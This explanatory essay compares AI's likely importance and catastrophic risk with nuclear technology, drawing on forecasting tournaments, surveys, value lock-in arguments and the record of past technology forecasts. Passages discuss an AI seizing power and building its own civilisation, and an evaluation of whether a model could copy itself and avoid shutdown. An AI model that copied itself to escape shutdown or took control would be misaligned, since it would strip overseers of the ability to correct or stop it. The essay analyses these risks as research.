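Michael and colleagues think the result understates serious concern about AI, because some respondents said they would have agreed with something milder than "all-out nuclear war". Others objected to the idea that AI makes decisions, since people choose its training data and how to use it. The 327 researchers were only about 5% of those eligible, and 58% of them were based in the United States. They answered before ChatGPT existed, so their views may well have changed.

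### Why do the groups disagree so much?

Experts in the tournament were more worried than superforecasters about every danger. People who gave high odds of a catastrophe from AI also tended to give high odds of one from nuclear war or pandemics, so part of the disagreement is about how dangerous the world is in general. But the two groups were much further apart on AI than on nuclear war.

Selection probably explains some of this. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One reader of the announcement noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suggested that those who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

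The institute also tried to find out whether the two sides disagreed because they hadn't listened to each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an experiment in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The participants read, wrote and held video calls for eight weeks. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

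Their question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4, so the sceptics' arguments were not the reason for those three changes.

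Misunderstanding can't explain much of the remaining gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The two sides also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

They disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics thought that killing every human would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI, and they had more faith in society's ability to respond. Over the next thousand years, their forecasts were much closer, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance and the concerned group a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad.

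Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions, to be settled before 2030, whose answers would bring the two sides closer. One of the best they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would discover that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer is expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

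Much of the rest comes from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. That assumption works well for forecasts a year or two ahead, on which superforecasters earned their reputation, but less well for something unprecedented. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans drove many large animals extinct, and expected a more intelligent AI to be just as dangerous to us. That analogy uses the right kind of event, but it relies on a single species, which nobody designed or supervised.

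The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reported that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate on the tournament's 38 shorter-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

The comparison with nuclear weapons depends heavily on which side is right. The sceptics' 0.12% is only about one and a half times the tournament superforecasters' estimate of the chance of nuclear extinction, while the concerned group's 20% is about 36 times the nuclear experts' estimate.

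### The two risks overlap

All of these ratios treat AI and nuclear weapons as separate dangers, but AI could cause a nuclear war. Some of the tournament's teams listed nuclear weapons among the ways an AI might kill people. The nuclear questions covered any "incidents involving nuclear weapons", whatever started them, so a war that an AI began could count under both headings:

P(either) = P(AI) + P(nuclear) − P(both)

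This overlap makes the two risks look more alike than they are. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI-triggered nuclear war accounts for one percentage point of both the superforecasters' 2.13% for AI and their 4% for nuclear weapons. Excluding that war leaves 1.13% and 3%, which makes AI about 0.4 times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe, down from about 0.5. Some of LEAP's forecasters argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others considered the non-AI dangers substantial.

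AI might also weaken deterrence without starting a war itself. Better analysis of sensor data might let a country find its enemy's submarines and mobile missiles and destroy them in a surprise attack. But the typical respondent to Williams and colleagues' survey would not have changed their forecast if missile submarines became easier to detect.

*Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?* (will_aldred, 2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, assumes much more capable AI. As of late October 2025, its 34 forecasters together gave a 30% chance that deterrence would no longer hold. On a related question, forecasters gave only an 8% chance that a third world war would have happened by five years after AGI. The two answers are compatible because deterrence could also end peacefully, for example if one country built defences that no missile could get through.

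## Would the effects of AI last longer than those of nuclear technology?

AI's effects could last far longer than those of nuclear technology, but the argument depends on AI much more capable than today's. Other sources of energy will probably replace reactors eventually. Nuclear weapons would change the distant future mainly through a war from which humanity never recovered. AI might keep one set of values or institutions in force for thousands or even millions of years, which no earlier technology has done.

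### Large changes that nobody could steer

A technology can change the world enormously without giving anyone much chance to improve the distant future. Garfinkel (2018) made this point in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, against a popular argument for working on AI. The argument is that future generations matter most, technology will make their world very different from ours, and AI will probably cause some of the largest changes, so anyone who cares about the distant future should work on AI. Garfinkel accepted most of the premises but thought the conclusion did not follow.

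Garfinkel's examples were electricity, the steam engine, the wheel and steel. It is hard to think of anything that people involved in their early development could have done to make the results lastingly better. An Englishman in 1780 who foresaw the industrial revolution and wanted it to go well could probably have done little that would still matter today. Garfinkel cares about leverage, which requires an outcome that could go either way and would then stay foreseeably good or bad far into the future.

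The Englishman did have one good opportunity, which was to join the campaign against the slave trade. It began in Britain in the 1780s, and the philosopher William MacAskill thinks it could easily have failed. The campaign changed laws and moral beliefs rather than machines. If AI offers unusual leverage, that is probably because decisions about AI could also settle which laws and beliefs survive.

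### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill proposed a way to estimate long-run value in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), and MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, gave it a mathematical form. They take an event, such as an invention or a decision, and some feature of the world that the event brings about or prolongs. Then:

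value added = significance × persistence × contingency

Persistence is how long the feature lasts if the event happens. Contingency is the fraction of that time that the event is responsible for. It equals 1 if the feature would never have existed otherwise, and 0 if it would have lasted just as long anyway. Significance is the average value the feature adds per year during the extra time due to the event, and it is negative if the feature is harmful.

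Suppose a company releases a drug that does 100 units of good a year for 50 years, until a better one replaces it. A rival would have released the same drug ten years later, so the contingency is 10 ÷ 50, or 0.2. Now suppose a parliament narrowly passes a law that does only 2 units of good a year but lasts 10,000 years. Without that vote, the law would have been in force for half as long.

| | Significance | Persistence | Contingency | Value added |
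| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug | 100 a year | 50 years | 0.2 | 1,000 |
| Law | 2 a year | 10,000 years | 0.5 | 10,000 |

The law does a fiftieth as much good as the drug each year, but it lasts long enough to do ten times as much good in total.

MacAskill and colleagues warn against simply putting averages into this formula when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose that a new government is equally likely to do 100 units of good a year for 10 years or 2 units a year for 1,000 years, and that nothing like it would otherwise exist. Its expected value is half of 1,000 plus half of 2,000, or 1,500. Multiplying the average significance (51) by the average persistence (505) gives 25,755, about seventeen times the correct figure. Someone who guesses the size and duration of AI's effects separately and then multiplies them could make the same mistake.

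### What lasts from reactors and bombs

Nuclear power's benefits mostly end when another source replaces it. Its longest-lasting benefit may be the 64 billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions that Kharecha and Hansen estimate it prevented, since some carbon dioxide stays in the air for thousands of years. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's central estimate of 0.45°C of warming per trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, reactors have prevented about 0.03°C of warming. Nuclear waste also stays dangerous for many thousands of years, but it should harm very few people if it is buried well. These effects have high persistence but low significance.

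Nuclear weapons could persist for as long as civilisation does. South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built, but nobody can erase the knowledge of how to make one.

The contingency of the bomb is probably low. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann detected nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and within months physicists in several countries saw that a chain reaction might be possible. Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union began work on a bomb during the Second World War. The United States succeeded first, six and a half years after the discovery, with a project that employed over 100,000 people. Few other governments could have afforded this in wartime, but several could have in peacetime, so someone would probably have built a bomb by the 1960s. If the American project brought nuclear weapons forward by ten years and they last for a thousand, the project's contingency is 0.01.

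Some decisions about the bomb were much more contingent. If the war had ended a few months earlier, for example, the United States might never have dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. That cut-off favoured five countries and is still in force nearly sixty years later. But India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have built weapons outside the treaty, so the rule has not limited the bomb to those five, even though most of the world accepted it.

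### Would humanity recover from a nuclear war?

Nuclear weapons would have their largest possible long-run effect if they were used in a war that ended civilisation. The BBC's *Why catastrophes can change the course of humanity* (2019) considers an all-out war among all nine nuclear-armed countries. It argues that the survivors of a catastrophe might never regain an advanced civilisation, and that recovering agriculture and industry would be especially important.

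Toby Ord thinks a permanent collapse is unlikely, even if the war caused a nuclear winter. In *The Precipice*, he points to New Zealand, which is unlikely to be a target, and south-eastern Australia. The sea would protect both from the worst of the cold. *Why I'm less optimistic than Toby Ord about New Zealand* quotes this passage and disputes it. Ord's argument is a strong reason to expect survivors, but a weaker reason to expect modern industry to survive. New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and imports most of its machinery and medicines.

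In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think a catastrophic nuclear winter is unlikely even after a full-scale war with today's arsenals, although other researchers disagree. They think it would be much more likely if arsenals became many times larger, which rapid AI-driven industrial growth could make possible.

Survivors would have some advantages over the people who built the first industrial economies, including books, high-yielding crops and refined metal in the ruins of cities. But earlier generations have extracted most of the coal and oil that was easy to reach. 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* includes Lewis Dartnell's ideas for rebuilding without much of either. Charcoal and water power could replace some of the coal, but no country has industrialised from scratch on those alone.

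Even a society that regained its technology might have different values. MacAskill and the philosopher Nick Beckstead have suggested that democracy and values in general would probably be worse after a collapse. *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?* disputes this for a war that leaves fewer than a billion people alive. Its author thinks democracy would quite likely survive or return, but is mainly uncertain and thinks earlier writers were too confident. If the author is right, a nuclear war could have very long-lasting effects on values, but nobody can say with much confidence whether they would be good or bad.

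Even a small chance that humanity never recovers from a catastrophe can account for most of the expected long-run harm. To take invented figures, suppose that a war makes the world half as good for 1,000 years, after which humanity recovers fully. The loss equals 500 years of the world as it was. Now suppose there is also a 1% chance that civilisation never recovers, and that it would otherwise have lasted a million years, about as long as a typical species of mammal. That 1% chance adds an expected loss of about 10,000 years, twenty times as much.

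Human extinction might also not end civilisation permanently. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill guesses that if humans died out and most other mammals did not, there is a better than even chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would one day settle our part of the universe. Rounding both guesses to 50% leaves a 25% chance that no civilisation replaces ours, so the loss from extinction is about 75% lower if the replacements would be as good as we are. There is very little evidence for these guesses, since a species able to build a technological civilisation has evolved only once that we know of, in at least 3.5 billion years of life on Earth.

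MacAskill expects that an AI that seized power would probably build its own civilisation. People who survived a nuclear war could start to rebuild, whereas people who had lost control to AI would first have to defeat an opponent more capable than themselves. An AI takeover therefore seems more likely to be permanent than a collapse after a nuclear war. Its long-run harm would depend on how much worse the AI's civilisation was than ours.

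### How AI could keep values in place

AI could also have permanent effects even if it obeyed people. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and lock-in* (2022) that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve detailed goals unchanged. Institutions run by AGI could then pursue those goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They define "lock-in" as an event that greatly reduces uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out. The world may keep changing afterwards, but within a much narrower range.

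No ruler has managed this because rulers die, their successors want different things, officials rebel, inventions upset the social order and rival countries invade. MacAskill describes how a dominant government with AGI might overcome these obstacles. The government would write a constitution and train an AGI to understand and enforce it. It would then give the AGI control of the police and army, which would consist of machines that obey the same constitution, and store copies of the system in many places so that no single disaster could destroy it. As the AGI learned and changed, the government could restart an original copy to check that the newer version still interpreted the constitution the same way. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American constitution means, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court.

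Nuclear weapons cannot do anything like this. They can deter a government's foreign enemies, but they do not keep its own officials and citizens loyal. The Soviet Union still had tens of thousands of warheads when it collapsed in 1991.

A government could extend its control into the distant future in stages. If it could secure its position for 10 years, it might use them to secure another 20, and those to secure another 40. MacAskill calls the point at which this becomes possible "lock-in escape velocity". If each step has a 90% chance of success, the government has a 17% chance (0.9^17) of completing 17 steps, which together last about 1.3 million years. If it instead faces a 10% risk of losing power in every decade, its chance of lasting even 1,000 years is about 1 in 38,000. The argument therefore depends on whether each period of control makes the next one more secure.

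History gives only weak support for lock-in. Some religions have lasted for thousands of years, but their teachings have changed a great deal. Garfinkel thought few other examples of lock-in had lasted even for centuries, and in 2018 he doubted that anyone would soon make irreversible decisions about AI. MacAskill replies that past upheaval does not mean upheaval will continue forever, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot. His argument shows that lock-in is possible, but not that AI will cause it.

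Even some supporters of the idea admit that the case is incomplete. Karnofsky argued that this century could be the most important in history, partly because AI might create societies that stay stable for billions of years. He later called his treatment of such lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century"*. *AGI and lock-in* is much more thorough, but it mostly covers what would be technically feasible, and a government that could fix its laws forever might choose not to.

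### A century of progress in a decade

Another reason to expect lasting effects from AI, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, is that people may have to make important decisions very quickly. They argue that once AI systems can do the intellectual work of human researchers, a century of technological progress could take less than ten years.

To convey what this would be like, they imagine the past century happening ten times faster. The first atomic test then comes around 200 days after the discovery of fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. Vasily Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that the administration would probably have chosen a much riskier course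 if it had had only 24 hours to decide.

If everything sped up equally, the same events would happen faster. But people cannot think or negotiate ten times faster, and elections and court cases keep to their usual timetables. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest imagining instead that technology advances as it did in the twentieth century but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

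Their forecast depends on how much research AI can do. They estimate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would take about 600 times as much research effort by the end of that decade, or 10,000 times as much if slow experiments and scarce equipment hold research back. In their conservative scenario, AI's research effort grows ten-million-fold in the ten years after it first matches that of humans. That is far more than either estimate requires, but more thinking may be a poor substitute for experiments in fields such as medicine. They reply that other fields could advance fast enough to make up for slower progress in these. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, MacAskill puts the chance that such an "intelligence explosion" begins within ten years at over one in three.

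Decisions made in a hurry can be reversed. The American Congress, for example, ended nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946 and restored it in 1958. Speed leads to lasting effects only if something prevents people from correcting their mistakes. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest several things that might, including armies of machines loyal to one leader and a world government with no rivals. They also mention claims to other star systems, which may be much easier to defend than to attack, so whoever arrived first could keep them indefinitely.

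Some obstacles to correction may be weaker than they seem. If AI improves gradually, people should see small failures before large ones, as Garfinkel argued in a 2020 interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. They would then have a chance to fix problems while AI systems were still fairly weak. But gradual progress would help less if the whole process took only a few years.

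### Would the effects wash out?

The effects of most actions fade or get lost among later events, and the same may be true of AI. In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that nothing we can do now will have more than a negligible positive influence a billion years from now. If an action's effects had a 99% chance of surviving each million years, their chance of surviving a billion years would be 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. Schwitzgebel considers even these odds generous.

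Schwitzgebel also doubts that we can tell which actions would help. To show how easy it is to invent a persuasive story, he sets out a case for starting a nuclear war. In his example, the war has a 5% chance of killing everyone, but otherwise frightens the survivors into being more careful, which cuts the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% per century. Humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years then rises from 13.3% to 14.0%. He isn't advocating war, but he thinks arguments about the distant future are often no better supported than this one.

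Schwitzgebel's calculation about survival is persuasive if the risk stays constant, but MacAskill expects AI to reduce the risk. Schwitzgebel thinks this is unlikely, because a system too rigid to change might fail to cope with an unexpected problem, and intelligent descendants would probably refuse to be bound by our values. An AGI could change its methods while keeping the same goals, which partly answers the first objection. The second is harder to assess, because MacAskill expects future rulers to be able to design the beings they govern, including what those beings want.

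A commenter on MacAskill's post objects that one culture could not stay dominant across many star systems, because messages cannot travel faster than light and the cultures of distant settlements would diverge. But each settlement could carry its own copy of the same AGI, so it would not need regular instructions from Earth.

To say whether lasting effects make the future better or worse, we also have to be able to predict their direction. MacAskill estimates that events this century will reduce the variance in the future's value (how widely the possibilities are spread) by about a third. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that a narrower range of possible futures can have the same average value as before. For example, people who lived forever might entrench their prejudices, or they might grow wiser. This is a good objection to treating all lock-in as bad, but a change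 can still matter enormously when its direction is unpredictable, as a coin toss between two very different futures would.

AI can be compared with nuclear technology over a thousand years rather than a billion. Schwitzgebel accepts that the effects of some present actions could stay good or bad for a thousand years, and thinks a nuclear war would plausibly be bad over that period. A government that used AI to stay in power for that long would have outlasted almost every political institution in history. Within the same period, something else will probably replace nuclear power, and humanity may well recover from any nuclear war it survives.

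### If AI is coming anyway

The contingency of AI may be as low as that of the bomb. Many companies and several governments are developing AI, so if one of them stopped, another would probably reach the same capabilities a few years later. If a company brings AGI forward by ten years, and AGI's effects last a million years, the company's contingency is 10 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.00001, and the company is responsible for only ten years of those effects.

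That calculation treats AGI as the same whoever builds it. If the first builder can lock in its values and a rival would have locked in different ones, the contingency of those values is close to 1. MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world after AGI. The world might change a great deal afterwards in either case, but which country dominates could still affect its whole future.

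Inventing AGI a few years early may therefore matter little in the long run, while a decision about who controls it could matter for as long as civilisation lasts. Similarly, someone would have built the nuclear bomb anyway, but a leader's decision in a crisis could have started a war. Less would depend on such decisions about AI if competition forced every builder to make much the same choices, or if AI never became capable enough to enforce a set of values. AI about as important as electricity could matter far more than nuclear power for a century and still leave as little room to shape the distant future as the steam engine did.

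## How reliable are forecasts of a technology's importance?

Most of the case for AI mattering more than nuclear technology rests on forecasts. Early forecasts of nuclear energy can now be checked, and experts were badly wrong in both directions. The most eminent nuclear physicist of the 1930s thought nobody would ever get useful power from the atom, while official planners in the early 1970s expected about ten times as much nuclear capacity as the world eventually built.

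### Rutherford's "moonshine"

At a scientific meeting in Leicester in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, reviewed a quarter-century of research on splitting atoms. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), *Nature*'s report of the meeting, records his warning that hopes of getting power from this work were "the merest moonshine".

He had a good reason. Physicists split nuclei by firing particles such as protons at them, and nearly all the protons missed. A hit could release a lot of energy, but accelerating all those protons took far more energy than the few hits released, as the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* explains.

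In London, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just fled Berlin, read about the speech. In *England 1933*, his later account, he describes crossing a street when it occurred to him that some element might absorb one neutron, split, and give off two. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them and they can reach a nucleus without being accelerated. The two neutrons would split two more atoms and release four neutrons, which would split four atoms and release eight. After 80 doublings the reaction would be splitting about 10^24 atoms, as many as in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard applied for a patent in the spring of 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

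Szilard was right that a chain reaction was possible, but he first suspected the wrong element, beryllium, which looked unstable only because the published mass of helium was wrong. The physicists he told were unmoved, and Patrick Blackett told him he would "have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England". Their caution was reasonable in 1933, since nobody knew of an element that could sustain a chain reaction. Five years later, Hahn and Strassmann found that uranium could split.

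Accounts of Rutherford's words also differ. One newspaper reported him as saying only that nobody could use atomic energy "with our present knowledge", which was true. The notes to *England 1933* quote a 1939 biography in which he says "we are not likely ever to be able to do so". That forecast proved wrong a little over nine years later, when the first reactor ran in Chicago.

Szilard had read H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free*, a novel from just before the First World War that imagined a war fought with atomic bombs in the 1950s. We remember the novel because such bombs turned out to be possible, and we have forgotten most of the imaginary inventions that turned out to be impossible, so we can't conclude from this example that novelists forecast better than physicists.

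### What did Strauss mean by "too cheap to meter"?

In September 1954, Lewis Strauss told science writers in New York that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter" at home. His son and a biographer later suggested that he was thinking of nuclear fusion, which his agency was then studying in secret. Fusion joins light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones as existing nuclear power stations do, and there is still no fusion power station.

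The speech gives little support to this reading. Strauss was listing what science had achieved in "15 short years", a period that goes back to the discovery that uranium could split. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, went through Strauss's papers and concluded that he meant ordinary reactors.

The phrase is also less extravagant than it sounds, because unmetered electricity need not be free. Most of the cost of a reactor is in building it, so a utility could sensibly charge each household a flat fee, as many cities did for water. Nor was the remark the official view, since in the same year the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress it hoped to bring the cost of nuclear electricity down to about that of electricity from other sources. Strauss's remark is therefore poor evidence of what experts generally believed in 1954.

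### The capacity forecasts of the 1970s

The official forecasts of the early 1970s are a better test because specialists made them after the first commercial reactors had run for years. The forecasts changed between editions, so the figures here are rounded.

| Nuclear capacity in 2000 | Forecast in the early 1970s | Actual | Forecast ÷ actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States (Atomic Energy Commission) | about 1,000 gigawatts | 97 gigawatts | about 10 |
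| World (IAEA) | over 4,000 gigawatts | 350 gigawatts | about 12 |

Part of the American error came from electricity demand. Consumption had been growing by about 7% a year, and at that rate it would have been six times as large in 2000 as in 1973, but it only doubled. Anyone who extended the trend would have overestimated demand by a factor of three. The rest of the error, another factor of about three, came from nuclear power's share of electricity, which fell short largely because reactors became so expensive to build.

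Neither mistake was ridiculous on its own, but multiplied together they made the Atomic Energy Commission's forecast ten times too high. Estimates of AI's economic effect also multiply several guesses together. In Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario, AI raises productivity by 3.1% by 2030. If that were ten times too high, the true gain would be 0.3%, about what reactors save worldwide, counting the deaths and carbon emissions they avoid. AI would then have no advantage over nuclear power. Korinek and colleagues are forecasting only a few years ahead, though, so their error should be smaller.

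### Is nuclear power the right precedent?

People who expect AI to disappoint often cite nuclear power, and they chose it knowing that it disappointed. Someone who chose the internet instead would draw the opposite lesson. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. Electricity also came to do far more than light streets and houses, its main early use.

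The accuracy of forecasts varied even within nuclear technology. Expectations for reactors were much too high, but people who feared in the 1930s that physicists might build a bomb of unprecedented power were right. Nuclear technology therefore serves as a warning against hype only if weapons are left out.

A fairer test would start with every technology that well-informed people once thought might transform the world, and count how many did. The list would include electricity and the internet, but also supersonic airliners, fusion power and colonies in space. There is no agreed list, and compiling one without hindsight is hard because failures are easier to forget.

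Nuclear history does support the weaker conclusion that confident forecasts of a new technology's importance can be wrong by a factor of ten, even when they come from the people who know it best. It gives us no reason to think that forecasts about AI are more likely to be too high than too low, or the reverse. Rutherford couldn't account for a discovery that nobody had yet made, and the planners of the 1970s misjudged costs and demand. Someone forecasting AI could easily make both kinds of mistake.

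### How well do experts forecast 25 years ahead?

Single anecdotes cannot show how often experts are right. The best systematic evidence over several decades comes from Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988 they asked 13 people, four of them experts on the spread of nuclear weapons, how likely various countries were to test a nuclear weapon and officially declare that they had it within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they put similar questions to 34 people, including 11 experts, and also asked which countries' borders would change. The last of these forecasts could not be checked until 2022.

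They scored each forecast with the Brier score:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. These are the average scores for the 25-year forecasts:

| Forecaster | Spread of nuclear weapons | Border changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone who always predicts no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |
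| Someone who always gives the true average rate | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Non-experts | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Experts | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The experts and non-experts both did better than a forecast based on the average rate, which is impressive because nobody could have known that rate in advance. On nuclear weapons, the experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that later declared them and 9% to the rest, compared with 52% and 13% from the non-experts. On borders, expertise made no difference to accuracy.

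The result for nuclear weapons depends on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea acquired them, and Tetlock and colleagues counted two of these countries twice because they had asked about them in both years. They also chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. They suggest that experts needed to know only a few things about each country, such as whether it had an active weapons programme and felt threatened. Nobody has a comparable list of factors for predicting how much a technology will matter.

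The 1997 group also forecast nuclear war. The experts gave an average chance of 5% within 10 years and 40% within 100. Those two answers fit together, according to the standard formula for a risk that stays constant and independent from one period to the next:

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − chance per period)^(number of periods)

A 5% chance in each of ten decades gives a 40% chance over a century (1 − 0.95^10). The non-experts gave 13% for the first ten years, which at the same rate would imply 75% over a century, but they answered 42%. People often underestimate how risk accumulates over time, and someone who forecasts AI's impact for 2040 and then for 2100 could make the same mistake.

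No nuclear war happened by 2022, so the experts, who had given it lower odds, scored better than the non-experts. If one had broken out before 2007, the experts would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 (lower is better). We can't tell whether they were right or lucky, because even if the true risk had been 5% a year, the world had a 28% chance of avoiding a nuclear war for those 25 years. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe have the same problem, since a year without one is consistent with both a tiny risk and a fairly large one.

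### How have forecasts of AI fared?

Experts have often underestimated how quickly AI would pass tests. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's review of its 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by 2025 and experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated progress on three widely used tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

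AI researchers have been surprised too. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. In October 2023, respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems. By 2026, AI systems were proving new theorems. It is debatable whether they have met the survey's high bar, but the expected 20-year gap now looks badly wrong.

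Technologies have tended to change work later than forecast. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. In 2025 American hospitals were still short of radiologists and were training record numbers of them. AI had become good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, and are still expected by law and by insurers to sign the reports.

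An experiment by METR in early 2025 found a similar gap in programming. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Economists expected 39% and AI specialists 38%. The tasks instead took 19% longer with AI. The trial was small and AI tools have improved greatly since, so it is weak evidence about programmers in 2026. But all three groups wrongly predicted that AI would save time, even though the tools already existed.

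These two errors can bias forecasts of AI's importance in opposite directions. Someone who considers only that experts underestimated test scores will probably expect too much by 2040, while someone who considers only the mistaken forecast about radiologists may dismiss systems far more capable than those of 2016. Both errors can occur in the same field because of the long delays between a capability and its use, which Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise.

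Forecasts of when AI will match people at everything are especially unstable. Grace and colleagues report when researchers expected a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years in little more than a year. In 2023, the date for every occupation was about 70 years later than the date for every task, although an occupation is hardly more than a collection of tasks. The form of the question also mattered. Researchers asked for the year by which the probability would reach a given level put a 50% chance for every task 17 years away, while those asked for the probability by a given year put it 34 years away.

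Researchers have since pushed back their forecasts for 15 of 18 tasks that appeared in the 2016 survey. Apparently they had been too optimistic about many particular tasks, but changed their minds much less about the general question.

### How often do inventions of this size appear?

Another way to judge a forecast is to start with a base rate, or how often similar events have happened. LEAP's experts give AI a 35% chance of reaching at least level 9 on Silver's scale by the end of 2040, about 15 years away. Level 9 is the level of agriculture and the printing press.

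Suppose that there have been ten inventions of this size in the 12,000 years since farming began. The number is a guess, but it fits Silver's description fairly well, since level 8 is for technologies of the century and each level is ten times as rare as the one below. The formula for repeated risks then gives:

chance in 15 years = 1 − (1 − 10/12,000)^15 = 1.2%

If we look only at the past century and count one such invention, nuclear weapons, we get:

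chance in 15 years = 1 − (1 − 1/100)^15 = 14%

The experts' figure is 28 times the first base rate and 2.5 times the second. Doubling the number of inventions in the long record would raise the first rate to only about 2.5%, so the choice of period matters much more than the exact count.

The recent record seems the better guide, because the world now has far more people, money and laboratories than it did for most of those 12,000 years. We can adjust the long record for population. Demographers' estimates imply roughly 110 billion births since farming began, and about 2 billion more should follow in the next 15 years. If inventions of this size have come at a steady rate of ten per 110 billion births, we would expect 0.18 of them in those 15 years, or about a 17% chance of at least one. This is close to the figure from the past century. The adjustment is still crude, because a farmer in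 3000 BC had much less chance to invent anything than an engineer does today.

However, a rate based on one invention is very uncertain. By the usual statistical methods, one event in a century is compatible with a true chance of anywhere from about 1% to about 50% over 15 years. The count also depends on how we rate nuclear weapons. If we judge them only by their effects so far and put them at level 8, the past century may have had no level 9 inventions.

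Both calculations also cover any invention, while the panel was asked only about AI. If we knew nothing about AI, its own base rate would therefore be lower. But AI already exists, works and attracts hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so it is a much more likely candidate than an invention picked at random. A base rate for technologies that had reached this stage would be more useful and probably higher, but calculating it would require the list of past candidates, which nobody has.

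### Should we presume that our own time is ordinary?

Some people defend using the long historical record because they think we should presume our own time is ordinary. Modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years. If the most important invention of all time were equally likely to come in any year so far, the chance of it falling within a particular 80-year lifetime would be less than 0.03%. Many earlier generations also believed they were living through a turning point, and most of them were wrong.

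This argument treats our century as if it were picked at random from all centuries. But about 7% of all the people who have ever lived are alive today, because the population has grown so much. If we count people instead of years, an event of this kind is over 200 times as likely to fall within our lifetimes.

Our time is also unusual. For most of history, living standards barely changed from one century to the next, whereas American output per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Karnofsky pointed out in 2021 that if an economy grew at that rate for another 8,200 years, it would have to be larger than today's entire world economy for every atom in the galaxy. Growth this fast can therefore occupy only a small part of a long history. This is a strong reply to the claim that nothing special is happening, but it does not show when the next great invention will come, or that it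 will be AI.

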